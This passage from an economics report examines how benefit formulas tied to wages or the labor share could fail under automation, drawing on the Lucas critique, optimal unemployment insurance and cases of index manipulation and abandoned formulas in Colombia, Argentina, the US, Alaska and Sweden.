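Lucas argues that a model's parameters can shift because people change their behavior when policy changes. In a footnote, he adds that the parameters can also drift for other reasons, such as new technology. Automation would mainly cause this second kind of drift. Wages could stop tracking hardship even if nobody changed their behavior in response to the benefit formula.

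The first problem has a partial solution. Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of a tax rule that was stable and well understood, since people would know what to expect. A published benefit formula has this advantage, provided the government keeps to it. But publishing a formula doesn't help if the index stops measuring what it used to.

Suppose a government notices that low wages and lost income went together in past slumps. It therefore pays everyone in the test economy's workforce of 60 half of any fall in the average wage below 1:

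payment per person = 0.5 × (1 − average wage), or zero if the average wage is 1 or more

The table compares an ordinary slump with the three test cases.

| | Ordinary slump | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a job | 58 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Average wage | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Earnings lost by people who are worse off | 4.9 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Total payments | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

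The rule covers about 30 percent of lost earnings in the slump and half in Case 3. In Case 1 the average wage has risen, so the rule pays nothing even though a third of the workers have no earnings.

Updating the rule with new data could make it worse. In Case 1, lost earnings coincide with a higher average wage, so a statistician using only recent data would conclude that payments should rise with wages. If the economy then moved to Case 3, the updated rule would pay nothing while everyone's pay was cut in half. Such a reversal is plausible because wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise for some time before they collapse, and data from just before the collapse would be the most misleading.

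The rule could also cause the problem that Lucas described. If a union bargains for the whole workforce, a pay cut of 0.10 costs each member only 0.05 after the payment, so the union has less reason to resist it. Wages would then fall further than predicted from past data, even if nobody tried to manipulate the index.

### A formula for the best unemployment benefit

Economists have a standard formula for how generous unemployment benefits should be. Baily derived it in 1978, and Chetty (2005), in *A General Formula for the Optimal Level of Social Insurance*, showed that it applies much more widely than economists had thought. In its simplest form, the best benefit is the one at which:

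risk aversion × fall in consumption = elasticity of unemployment

The fall in consumption is how much less people consume when unemployed, as a share of what they consume when employed. Higher benefits make it smaller.

Risk aversion measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar rises as a person's consumption falls. If it is 3, a 10 percent fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 30 percent more.

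The elasticity measures how much benefits affect job search. If it is 0.5, raising benefits by 10 percent makes people spend 5 percent more time unemployed. Giving the unemployed another dollar then costs workers about $1.50, because the government also has to pay benefits for longer. The increase is worthwhile if an extra dollar is worth at least 50 percent more to someone without a job than to someone with one.

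Suppose consumption falls by 25 percent when there are no benefits, and by proportionally less as benefits replace more of a worker's pay. With a risk aversion of 3 and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes:

3 × 25% × (1 − share of pay replaced) = 0.5

The best benefit is then a third of previous pay. This version sets benefits too low, because people's need for money rises faster and faster as their consumption falls. Chetty corrects for this by multiplying the left side by 1 + ½ × prudence × fall in consumption, where prudence measures the strength of this effect. With a prudence of 4, the best benefit in the example rises to 47 percent of pay.

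The formula's main advantage is that it needs only a few estimates. It doesn't require a full model of how people borrow, save, buy private insurance or rely on a spouse's income, because all of these already affect the measured fall in consumption. Chetty warns that this simplicity also lets researchers combine estimates that contradict each other without noticing.

### Why the estimates may not carry over

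Chetty assumes that benefits don't affect wages or the number of jobs, and that one person's job search doesn't affect anyone else's chances. These simplifications are reasonable when a few percent of workers are between jobs, but much less so in Case 1, where 60 people compete for 40 jobs.

The elasticity is a particular problem because estimates of it come from labor markets where most people who look for work eventually find it. Chetty notes that these estimates are broadly similar in places with different benefit levels, which is some evidence that the elasticity is stable.

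Suppose people spend 5 percent of their working lives unemployed, and the elasticity of that share with respect to benefits is 0.5. A 10 percent increase in benefits then raises the share by 0.25 percentage points. If people are unemployed a third of the time, the same elasticity implies an increase of 1.7 points. But the same benefit increase seems unlikely to discourage nearly seven times as much work when the main obstacle is a lack of jobs.

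A government that relied on its old elasticity estimate would perversely cut benefits just as a third of the workforce lost their jobs. The general version of Chetty's formula divides the elasticity by the share of time that people work, because unemployment also reduces tax revenue. This hardly matters when people work 95 percent of the time. When they work only two-thirds of the time, it raises an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.75, and the best benefit in the example falls from 47 to 27 percent of pay. In the simple version, the best benefit falls to zero.

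Consumption could also fall more than it did in past data. Chetty points out that researchers usually compare people's consumption shortly before and shortly after a job loss. Many people can get by on savings for a few months but not for years. If consumption without benefits fell by 40 percent instead of 25, the best benefit under the simple formula would rise from 33 to 58 percent of pay.

### When there aren't enough jobs

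*A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (Landais, Michaillat and Saez, 2015) extends the formula to include employers' decisions. In one version of the model, people compete for a limited number of jobs. If one applicant stops trying, another gets the job, so total employment stays the same.

Two elasticities measure how unemployment benefits affect unemployment. The microelasticity measures the effect among the people who receive the benefits, assuming their chances of finding a job for a given search effort stay the same. Researchers can estimate it by giving higher benefits to a few people in one labor market. The macroelasticity measures the effect on total unemployment, so researchers have to compare whole labor markets to estimate it. When jobs are scarce, the macroelasticity is smaller than the microelasticity, because other people take some of the jobs that recipients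 would have taken.

The formula then becomes:

best benefit = Baily-Chetty benefit + (1 − macroelasticity ÷ microelasticity) × gain from a tighter labor market

A tighter labor market has more vacancies relative to how hard people are searching for work. This helps job seekers but makes recruiting more expensive for employers. In a slump, the net effect of tightening is positive because unemployment is hard on people and recruiting is easy. It becomes negative when workers are already hard to find.

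A companion paper with the same main title, by Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018), applies the formula to the United States. By that formula, the best benefit replaces about 33 percent of pay in booms and 50 percent in slumps. This measure includes the taxes people start paying when they take a job. The actual American rate averaged 42 percent, counting people whose benefits had run out. Landais, Michaillat and Saez conclude that extending benefits after the 2008–09 recession was right and that ending the extensions in 2014 was premature.

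The result depends on whether the microelasticity or the macroelasticity is larger. Higher benefits can also push up wages, because workers can afford to turn down low offers, and employers may then create fewer jobs. If this effect is strong enough, the macroelasticity is larger and benefits should be lower in slumps. If the elasticities are equal, benefits should stay the same in slumps and booms. Landais and colleagues think the evidence favors a smaller macroelasticity, but they test all three possibilities because the estimates are uncertain.

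### As job search stops mattering

Automation could weaken the link between job search and employment in two ways. If the number of jobs is fixed, searching harder still helps a person get a job ahead of other applicants, but it doesn't raise total employment. If machines are cheaper than people at nearly everything, searching harder barely helps anyone.

In the second situation, the microelasticity approaches zero. The next table shows how this changes the best benefit in the earlier example, without the adjustment for time spent working.

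| Elasticity | Best benefit, simple formula | Best benefit, with Chetty's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% of pay | 47% of pay |
| 0.25 | 67% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 87% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

When benefits no longer discourage useful job search, there is no reason under the formula to leave people without jobs worse off than workers. But Landais and colleagues show that even then, full replacement would be too generous if benefits still pushed up wages and reduced hiring when unemployment was already too high.

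They find something similar when the number of jobs is fixed. Benefits then destroy no jobs, but employers spend more on recruiting because fewer people apply, so full replacement is still too much. This objection to full replacement should weaken under mass unemployment. Recruiters make up about 2.3 percent of the American workforce, and the formula divides the recruiting cost that unemployment saves by the unemployment rate. If recruiting stayed at that level while unemployment rose from 6 to 33 percent, this term would shrink by about four-fifths.

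The formula also leaves out who receives the income from capital, which matters much more under automation. In Case 1, total wages are 60 and output is 200. If the government could share only wages, full insurance would give each of the 60 people 1. Landais and colleagues' model instead assumes that profits are shared equally, or that the government taxes them fully and distributes the money. This is a convenient simplification in an ordinary recession, but in Case 1 it raises the payment to 3.3 per person, more than three times as much.

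The formula doesn't help in Case 3 because it is designed to reduce the gap between people with and without jobs, and everyone in Case 3 has a job.

### Is the Lucas critique important in practice?

Many economists accept Lucas's logic but doubt that it matters much in practice. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tested whether it does by simulating an economy in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its interest-rate rule. The changes were about as large as those researchers had estimated for the Federal Reserve since the 1960s.

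Rudebusch then fitted a simple model that ignores expectations, the kind Lucas warned against, to the simulated data. If the critique was important, the model's estimates should have changed noticeably when the central bank changed its rule. A standard statistical test would show a change in about 5 percent of samples by chance. The test typically showed one in about 6 percent of samples, and in no more than 16 percent for any version of the economy. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, that maximum rose from 16 to 45 percent.

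*The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) replies that the test was too weak. The test assumes that the model's random errors are equally large before and after the policy change. But a better policy can make the economy less volatile, which makes the errors smaller and the change harder to detect. When Lubik and Surico allow for this, they find that the critique matters in both simulated and real American data.

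A more sophisticated model isn't necessarily safer. Economists built some models on supposedly permanent features, such as people's preferences, so that the models would survive policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) developed tests of such models. According to Rudebusch, their later work found that one of these models, with very forward-looking behavior, was also unstable.

This debate is only weakly relevant to automation, whichever side is right. Rudebusch changed the central bank's rule but kept the equations for output and inflation fixed. Automation would change production and what determines wages, both of which that experiment holds constant. Rudebusch also warns that a model that was stable across past policy changes may still be unsuitable for studying changes outside historical experience.

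The results also suggest that governments could be slow to notice a failing rule. Rudebusch's test used 30 years of quarterly data under each policy and the exact date of the change. A benefits agency might have only a few years of data and no clear date for the change. Stable statistics would therefore be weak evidence that an old formula still worked.

### Rules that need fewer estimates

Another response to the critique is to tie payments to the loss they are meant to cover. The rule that failed in Case 1 depended on an estimated link between the average wage and lost income. A rule that paid each person half of their own lost earnings wouldn't need that estimate. In Case 1, it would pay 0.5 to each of the 20 people without jobs, at a total cost of 10, or 5 percent of output. In Case 3, it would pay 0.25 to each of the 60 workers, the same as the rule based on the average wage.

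This reply applies to an unprecedented change much better than Rudebusch's results do, because the payment depends on the loss, whatever causes it. The payment still doesn't cover people who never had a job to lose. The government would also have to decide how much of the loss to replace and how to pay for it, and past data would be a poor guide to both.

A direct rule also makes Lucas's original problem worse. One person's decisions hardly affect the average wage, so a payment based on it gives nobody much reason to work less. Under the direct rule, a person in Case 1 who finds a job that pays 1 loses a benefit of 0.5, so the job raises their income by only 0.5. As with unemployment insurance, this disincentive matters less when jobs are scarce.

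During a partial transition, jobs could be scarce in some occupations, such as bookkeeping, and plentiful in others, such as data center construction. An elasticity estimated for the whole country would then be too high for the bookkeepers and too low for the builders, and a single replacement rate based on it would be wrong for both.

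## Who can manipulate the index, and how

So far, people and firms have responded to formulas without trying to distort the numbers behind them, but once money depends on a number, some people have a reason to change it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

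Manipulation makes the index less accurate, unlike the honest changes in behavior that Lucas wrote about. Suppose a payment starts when a region's unemployment rate reaches 10 percent. If generous benefits lead people to search longer for a job, unemployment really is higher. If officials record employed people as unemployed, the rate rises although nobody has lost work. A government can respond to longer searches by changing the benefit, but it can stop false records only by protecting the measurement.

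The law isn't a reliable guide to the difference. Some of the most effective ways to distort an index are legal.

### Households and local officials

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidized health insurance. Municipalities interviewed families about their housing, utilities, education and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less.

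Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and this drop grew over the following years.

One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31. Nationally, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them scored below 47. In a 1993 household survey, when nothing depended on the score, only about half of respondents scored below 47. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, which suggests that someone usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score.

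Colombia's 1999 recession would not explain the gap exactly at 47, because it would have lowered scores generally. Scores calculated from a separate 2003 survey had no such gap. The gap was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. Some of them may have been in need, so some of the money they received may not have been wasted.

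Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its scoring formula secret. Researchers still found manipulation by individuals under the new system. Secrecy also makes it hard for families to check whether the government scored them correctly.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, a study of a national welfare program in Georgia, that households can manipulate a benefit without officials' help. No household could noticeably change a national wage index, but the rule considered earlier, which replaces part of each person's own lost earnings, would give people a reason to hide income.

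### Owners who take their pay as profit

An ordinary American corporation pays tax on its profits, and its owners pay tax again on their dividends. A "pass-through" business pays no corporate tax, and its owners report the profits on their personal tax returns. Many owners work in their business, so they can call their income either wages or profit. In 2017 a high-earning owner of an ordinary corporation saved 7.1 percent in tax by choosing wages, while an owner of an S corporation, a common type of pass-through, saved 3.8 percent by choosing profit.

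*The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) studied 183,000 ordinary corporations that became S corporations. In the year they switched, their reported labor costs fell by 2.29 percent of sales and their profits rose by a corresponding amount. Such a sudden change is much more likely to come from relabeling labor costs as profits than from new technology.

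In official figures, the labor share of the corporate sector fell from 62.9 percent in 1978 to 57.9 percent in 2017. After adjusting for the growth of pass-throughs, Smith and colleagues put the 2017 figure at 59.5 percent. Tax-driven changes therefore explain about 32 percent of the decline, or between 27 and 40 percent under other assumptions.

Only about half of this adjustment comes from relabeled pay at S corporations, and the rest comes from the growth of partnerships, such as law firms and consultancies. Partnerships tend to have high labor shares, but official statistics exclude them from the corporate sector, so the index can fall when a business changes its legal form.

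The largest S corporations, with sales above $100 million, showed no relabeling. But large companies often pay skilled employees partly in shares, and Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) notes that some of this pay can count as capital income. *Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2023) finds that including equity pay in labor income reduces the decline in manufacturing's labor share by about a third. This estimate and the pass-through study's cover different parts of the economy, so adding them would be wrong.

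Most of the decline in the corporate labor share remains after the pass-through adjustment. Labor's share of national income also reached a new low in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared accepts that relabeling explains about a third of the fall but argues that the rest reflects a real loss of bargaining power.

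The owners who relabeled their pay were trying to lower their taxes and had no reason to care about the labor share. As a side effect, a benefit proportional to the corporate labor share would have been about 2.7 percent lower in 2017 under the official figure than under the adjusted one.

### Argentina's inflation figures

A government that owes indexed payments may also control the agency that publishes the index. In January 2007, after inflation had passed 12 percent, Argentina's government took control of the national statistics office and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo 2021) notes that the government had earlier tried to identify which shops the office sampled.

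*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) compares official inflation rates with rates calculated from prices that software collected from supermarket websites every day from October 2007 to March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the average online rate was close to the official one. In Argentina it was 20.14 percent a year, compared with an official 8.38 percent. A second Argentine supermarket gave a similar result, as did a basket of goods under price controls.

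Online prices more than doubled over the period, while the official index rose by 35 percent. A benefit linked to the official index would have lost about a third of its buying power at the supermarket. The false figures also understated poverty. Using online prices, Cavallo estimates that 25.9 percent of people were poor, compared with 9.9 percent in official data.

The government may have wanted to pay less interest on inflation-linked bonds, but Cavallo thinks it more likely that officials were hiding a rise in inflation that they expected to be temporary. In both 2011 and 2012, the government raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent, which was much closer to the inflation rate measured from online prices than to the official rate. Meanwhile, it threatened fines and jail for economists who published other estimates.

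### A billion-euro dispute over a growth rate

Argentina had also issued securities that paid investors extra when its economy grew faster than expected. The false inflation figures could cost the government money on these securities, because removing too little inflation from GDP makes real growth look higher. The International Monetary Fund was concerned that Argentina was overstating its GDP and pressed it to update its methods.

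Argentina's GDP-linked securities paid only if real GDP and its growth both exceeded levels set in advance. For 2013, growth had to exceed about 3.2 percent. In March 2014 the statistics office began measuring GDP in 2004 prices instead of 1993 prices, a routine update called rebasing. Measured this way, growth in 2013 was 2.93 percent, so Argentina said it owed nothing. Its economy ministry had earlier budgeted for a payment, using projections in the old prices.

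Investors sued in London, and the case turned on how to adjust the schedule after a rebasing. The contract multiplied each year's scheduled GDP by that year's GDP in new prices divided by its GDP in old prices. GDP then passed the test if:

GDP in new prices > scheduled GDP × (GDP in new prices ÷ GDP in old prices)

The new figure cancels out, so the test is whether GDP in old prices was above the original schedule. It also cancels out in the growth test. Argentina argued for a single ratio, taken from 2012, which would have kept the growth requirement at about 3.2 percent in the new prices.

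In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, the High Court judge, Picken (2023), agreed with the investors about the contract and declined to decide whether Argentina had acted in bad faith. The court ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest (39 Essex Chambers, *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities*, 2023). Argentina lost its appeal, and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear the case (Buenos Aires Times, *Argentina rejected by UK Supreme Court in US$1.5-billion bond case*, 2024). A New York judge rejected similar claims worth more than $650 million, according to Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell.

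The dispute is therefore much weaker evidence of manipulation than the inflation figures are. But it shows that a legitimate change in method can be as costly as a dishonest one when a large payment depends on a sharp threshold.

### How a firm could change its numbers

Automation would give firms more ways to affect an index, because many would be reorganizing their workforces anyway. Suppose a company has 10 managers who earn 200 each and 90 other workers who earn 40 each, below the national average. Its value added is 8,000. The table shows how four changes would affect its figures if the amount produced stayed the same and pay in shares didn't count as wages.

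| | Firm's average wage | Firm's labor share | National indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 56 | 70% | |
| Outsource the 90 workers at the same pay | 200 | 45% | No change |
| Pay managers half in shares | 46 | 58% | Average wage and labor share fall |
| Reclassify the 90 workers as self-employed | 200 | 45% | Average wage rises, labor share may fall |
| Replace the 90 workers with machines | 200 | 25% | Average wage rises, labor share falls |

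Only the last change involves automation. In the other three, the same people do the same work for the same total pay. Keeping a few highly paid managers raises the firm's average wage to 200 whether it outsources, reclassifies or replaces everyone else, so the average alone can't show whether machines have taken over any work.

Who gains from manipulating the index depends on the formula. Under a wage-indexed benefit, recipients gain when the average wage rises, and the government saves money when it falls. If a tax on firms rose as the labor share fell, firms would want a high labor share, and owners who work in their firms could raise it by relabeling their profits as salaries. Firms would want a low labor share if a fall in the share triggered subsidies for retaining workers.

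Payroll taxes already encourage firms to use self-employed workers instead of employees, and encourage owners to take their pay as profit. In a pension program funded by payroll taxes, both practices reduce revenue directly, even if nobody intends to affect the index.

### One firm against a national index

A small firm has almost no influence on a national average wage. Suppose it reclassifies 1,000 workers who earn $30,000 each as self-employed. If about 170 million workers earn an average of $72,800, removing these 1,000 raises the average by 25 cents. In a sector of 100,000 workers with an average wage of $100,000, the same reclassification raises the average by 0.7 percent.

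The national labor share is just as hard to move. US gross domestic income was about $32.2 trillion a year in mid-2026, and workers received 50.4 percent of it as wages and benefits, according to the Tax Foundation. A firm that relabeled $40 million of wages as profit would lower the national labor share by about 0.0001 percentage points. In a sector with an income of $20 billion, the same relabeling would lower the sector's labor share by 0.2 points.

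A shift of 0.2 points could be very valuable near a threshold. Suppose the government pays firms in the sector a total of $500 million to retain workers once the labor share falls below 50 percent, and the true share is 50.1 percent. The next table compares this trigger with a smooth formula, under which the payment rises steadily from zero at 52.5 percent to $500 million at 47.5 percent.

| | Payment at 50.1% | Payment at 49.9% | Gain for a firm that gets 1% of the money |
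|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 50% | $0 | $500 million | $5 million |
| Smooth formula | $240 million | $260 million | $200,000 |

The reward for relabeling is 25 times larger under the threshold rule. Most of the AI triggers that Bores and Anthropic propose would use thresholds. One of Bores's would be especially easy to manipulate because it would depend on wages in "affected sectors."

Firms can also distort national indexes. Thousands of small decisions can add up if taxes push them all in the same direction, as they did with pass-throughs. A single firm could also matter if automation concentrated income in a few companies. In Case 2, where output is 200 and wages are 60, if one AI company earned a profit of 20 and reported it in another country, measured output would fall to 180 and the labor share would appear to be 33 percent instead of 30.

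### What the defenses cost

A smooth formula makes manipulation less rewarding but spends money when the need is less clear. In the example, it pays $240 million at a labor share where the threshold formula pays nothing. It also gives firms a small incentive to cheat at every point between 47.5 and 52.5 percent, not just near 50. Some benefits, such as Colombia's health insurance, are hard to provide in small steps.

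Audited tax records are harder to falsify than interview answers, but they wouldn't have prevented American business owners from relabeling wages as profits, because the owners did this in the tax records themselves, usually legally. S corporation owners must pay themselves "reasonable" wages, but the IRS rarely challenges the amounts. Taxing wages and profits at the same rate would remove the main reason to relabel, but it would require raising taxes on profits or giving up revenue from taxes on wages.

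Audits also take time, and waiting for them would add to the lag in wage data. That would be too slow for emergency support after a wave of layoffs.

Requiring several indexes to show a loss before a payment starts makes the trigger harder to manipulate, but also more likely to miss a real loss. A payment that required both higher unemployment and a lower average wage would not start in any of the three test cases. In Case 1, unemployment rises but so does the average wage, and in Case 3, wages fall but everyone keeps a job. If either condition were enough, the payment could start in Cases 1 and 3, but anyone who wanted to trigger it could manipulate whichever number was easier.

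An independent statistical office protects best against manipulation by the government, especially if the law prevents ministers from firing its staff over an unwelcome number. The government then gives up control over figures that may cost it a lot of money. Independence also doesn't settle whether payments follow the old series or the new one when the office changes its methods for good reasons. A benefit law would need to specify this in advance, and the office might have to keep publishing both.

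Outside measurements provide another check. Cavallo collected Argentine prices from abroad, so the government couldn't interfere. Payroll companies' data could provide a similar check on wages, but the data cover only some employers, and the companies could have a stake in the result if their clients' taxes or subsidies depended on it.

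## Whether governments keep to the formula

An accurate index and a sensible formula only help if the government pays what the formula prescribes. Britain suspended the triple lock for a year, and Dutch governments departed from their link to wages almost as soon as it became law. This can happen even when politicians are honest, because a promise that was the best policy when the government made it can be costly to keep later.

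### Why well-meaning governments break promises

Kydland and Prescott explained this problem of time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it won't build dams to protect any houses there. But if people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect the houses, and everyone knows it. So people build there, and the government builds the dams.

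The government in this example is unselfish and well informed, and it makes the best decision at each point given what has already happened. The result is still worse than if it had been able to bind itself at the start. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem can arise even if all households are identical, so it doesn't depend on a conflict between rich and poor.

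Taxes on machines create the same problem. In the version of the test economy based on Restrepo's model, 60 workers and 40 machines produce 100. Investors could build 100 more machines that would each earn 1 a year, but they will only build them if they expect to keep at least 0.7 of that 1 after tax.

| | New machines | Output | Tax from new machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government promises a 25% tax and keeps its promise | 100 | 200 | 25 |
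| Government promises 25%, then charges 75% | 100 | 200 | 75 |
| Investors expect 75% from the start | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Once the machines exist, raising the tax to 75 percent triples the revenue without reducing output, because the owners still earn more by running the machines than by scrapping them. But investors who expect the increase won't build the machines. In later work on taxation, Kydland and Prescott argue more generally that a government that recalculates the best tax plan, taking past decisions as given, will arrive at a different plan from its original one.

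A government is less tempted to raise the tax when machines wear out quickly. If the 100 machines last four years, the higher tax brings in an extra 200 in total. After that, nobody replaces them and the government loses 25 a year, which cancels the gain after another eight years. If they last 20 years, the extra revenue is 1,000, and it takes 40 years of losses to cancel it. Computer chips become obsolete within a few years, so a promise to their owners should be somewhat more credible than a promise to the owners of a dam.

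Governments are tempted to promise a generous transfer formula and cut it when it becomes expensive. Suppose workers in the test economy expect a pension of 0.5 and therefore save nothing. If the government cuts the pension to 0.3 after they retire, it spends 6 less a year on 30 pensioners. The workers would have saved if they had known about the cut, but once they have retired it is too late.

Automation could force a government to choose between its promises to pensioners and to investors. In Case 2, output doubles and wages stay the same. Keeping pensions at 15 percent of output then costs 30, but the payroll tax still raises only 15. The government would need a tax of about 11 percent on capital income to pay the rest. If it had also promised investors no new taxes, it would have to break one of the promises.

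### Medicare's payment formula

In 1997 Congress adopted a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate to limit what Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, spent on doctors. It adjusted doctors' fees by comparing spending with a target that grew with GDP. If spending exceeded the target, fees were supposed to fall.

According to Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* (2015), the formula for Medicare physician payments worked more or less as intended at first. Then it began to require larger and larger cuts, of nearly 30 percent in some years and 21 percent in 2015. Congress kept postponing them. Relias Media's *Congress Repeals Sustainable Growth Rate* counts 17 short-term patches in about a decade, at a cost of $150 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (2014) describes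 one that lasted three months, until the end of March 2014, and another that lasted a year.

Each time Congress postponed a cut, the next one grew because the target was cumulative, which made it harder to return to the formula. If spending grows by 5 percent a year and the target by 3 percent, bringing spending back to the target takes a cut of about 2 percent after one year but 9 percent after five, even if the government doesn't try to recover the earlier excess.

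Congress repealed the formula in April 2015. The new law specified the fee increases directly, according to the 2015 *Report to the Congress* by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Brookings reports that many doctors had still worried about the formula's large cuts, although most observers had long understood that they would never happen. The formula had thus lost most of its power to control spending.

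### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays almost every resident a yearly dividend from the income of its oil-wealth fund, the Permanent Fund. The dividend doesn't depend on wages, but it is a good test of whether a government will keep to a formula when it needs the money for something else.

Under the formula the Alaska Supreme Court describes in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the state takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years, sets aside half of that for dividends and divides it equally among eligible residents. Total dividends therefore equal about half of the fund's average yearly income.

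Alaska followed the formula until 2016. That year the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion, but Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half of it, and each resident received $1,022. The next year the legislature chose to spend less than the formula required, the Anchorage Daily News (2017) reported. The state has set the amount politically ever since. The table compares three years and takes the latest formula amount from the Legislative Finance Division's *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*.

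| | Formula amount | Amount approved | Share of formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,362 million | $696 million | 51% |
| 2017 | about $1,500 million | about $670 million | 45% |
| 2026 | $2,366 million | $674 million | 28% |

Alaska's dividend formula would have paid about $3,700 per person in 2026. An early draft of the state House budget included no dividend, according to the Juneau Independent. Residents eventually got $1,000, plus a separate $200 energy payment (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026)).

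One current and two former legislators sued over the 2016 veto. They argued that the 1976 constitutional amendment that created the fund allowed a law to send its income to residents without a yearly vote. The court ruled that the amendment protects the fund's principal, which the state can't spend without changing the constitution again, but that the income is subject to the normal budget process and the governor's veto. Alaska's founders had prohibited laws that reserve revenue for a particular purpose because they wanted future governments to keep control of spending. The formula remains in state law, but nobody can force the state to follow it.

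The state had a serious reason to depart from the formula. In January 2026, the nonpartisan Legislative Finance Division projected that paying the formula dividend and letting other spending grow with inflation would create a $1.8 billion deficit in the coming fiscal year, and would drain one of the state's reserves by 2028 and another by 2033. Legislators could have imposed new taxes or cut services instead, but for most of the decade they have preferred to cut the dividend.

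Voters still have some influence. Brooks, a reporter in Juneau, notes that dividends have been larger in election years since 2020. According to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, the dividend was $1,114 in 2021, $3,284 in the election year of 2022 and $1,312 in 2023. Oil prices were also unusually high in 2022, so the election probably explains only part of the increase.

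Walker, campaigning to become governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That equals less than three years of dividends under the formula, but ten years at the 2025 rate of $1,000. After years of paying less than the formula requires, a government can therefore end the program with a smaller final payment.

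### Sweden's automatic brake

Sweden indexes pensions to the average wage, with a brake that automatically reduces them when the system can't afford them. Settergren (2019), one of the formula's designers, explains that indexing to the average wage keeps the incomes of retirees and workers moving together, while indexing to total wages protects the system's finances when the number of workers falls.

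Each year the Swedish Pensions Agency calculates a balance ratio:

balance ratio = (value of future contributions + pension reserve funds) ÷ pensions owed

When the balance ratio is below 1, the agency multiplies the normal wage adjustment by it. Sweden normally raises pensions by wage growth minus 1.6 percentage points, because it pays higher pensions at the start of retirement in exchange for slower growth later. If wages grew by 3 percent, pensions would rise by about 1.4 percent. With a balance ratio of 0.97, they would fall by about 1.7 percent (1.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1.016 ≈ 0.983). Once the finances recover, pensions grow faster until they have caught up.

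The 2008 financial crisis was the first real test. About 60 percent of the reserve funds was in shares, according to the Center for Retirement Research (2009), and the ratio fell below 1. Before the first cut, parliament softened the calculation by using the funds' average value over three years, and the government reduced pensioners' taxes. But it kept the brake, and pensions fell by 3.0 percent in 2010 and 4.3 percent in 2011. Sweden later weakened the brake again, so only a third of any gap counts in a given year.

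Barr and Diamond (2011) criticize the design in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* because it can impose large shocks on retirees and give workers unintended gains. These are good reasons to soften it, and they also make the formula's survival more impressive.

In Case 1, where a third of the workers lose their jobs, the brake would have a much larger effect. Without reserve funds, the ratio would fall to 0.67 (15 ÷ 22.5), and the brake would bring the pension back from 0.75 to 0.5, keeping the program solvent. In Cases 2 and 3, costs and contributions still match, so the brake would do nothing while pensions fell behind the economy.

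### What the lasting formulas had in common

The size of the required change seems to affect whether governments keep to a formula. Sweden carried out cuts of 3 and 4 percent, while Congress refused to make cuts of more than 20 percent. Governments can more easily keep to a formula that makes small corrections every year than to one that lets a gap build up, but automation could require large corrections all at once.

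Political support also helped Sweden keep to its formula. *Politics and Organized Interests in Swedish Pension Policy* (Anderson 2021) describes a broad compromise in the 1990s that still shapes policy, so a party that abandoned the formula would have broken an agreement with its rivals. Doctors opposed the Medicare cuts, which few people had a strong interest in defending.

The source of the money also matters. Alaska's dividend competes with schools and health care for the same income and needs a new vote every year. American Social Security has its own tax and pays benefits without a yearly vote, and its wage-indexed formula has lasted since 1977. But the program's trust fund has so far covered the cost. Alaska also kept to its formula for more than three decades, until the state ran short of money, so a long record in good times is weak evidence of what a government will do in a shortfall.

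### Who can enforce a promise

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have an influential theory of when people can trust a promise to share wealth. They developed it to explain why European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century. The poor could sometimes threaten a revolution, and the elite could respond by promising to redistribute. But once the threat faded, the elite would have no reason to keep its promise.

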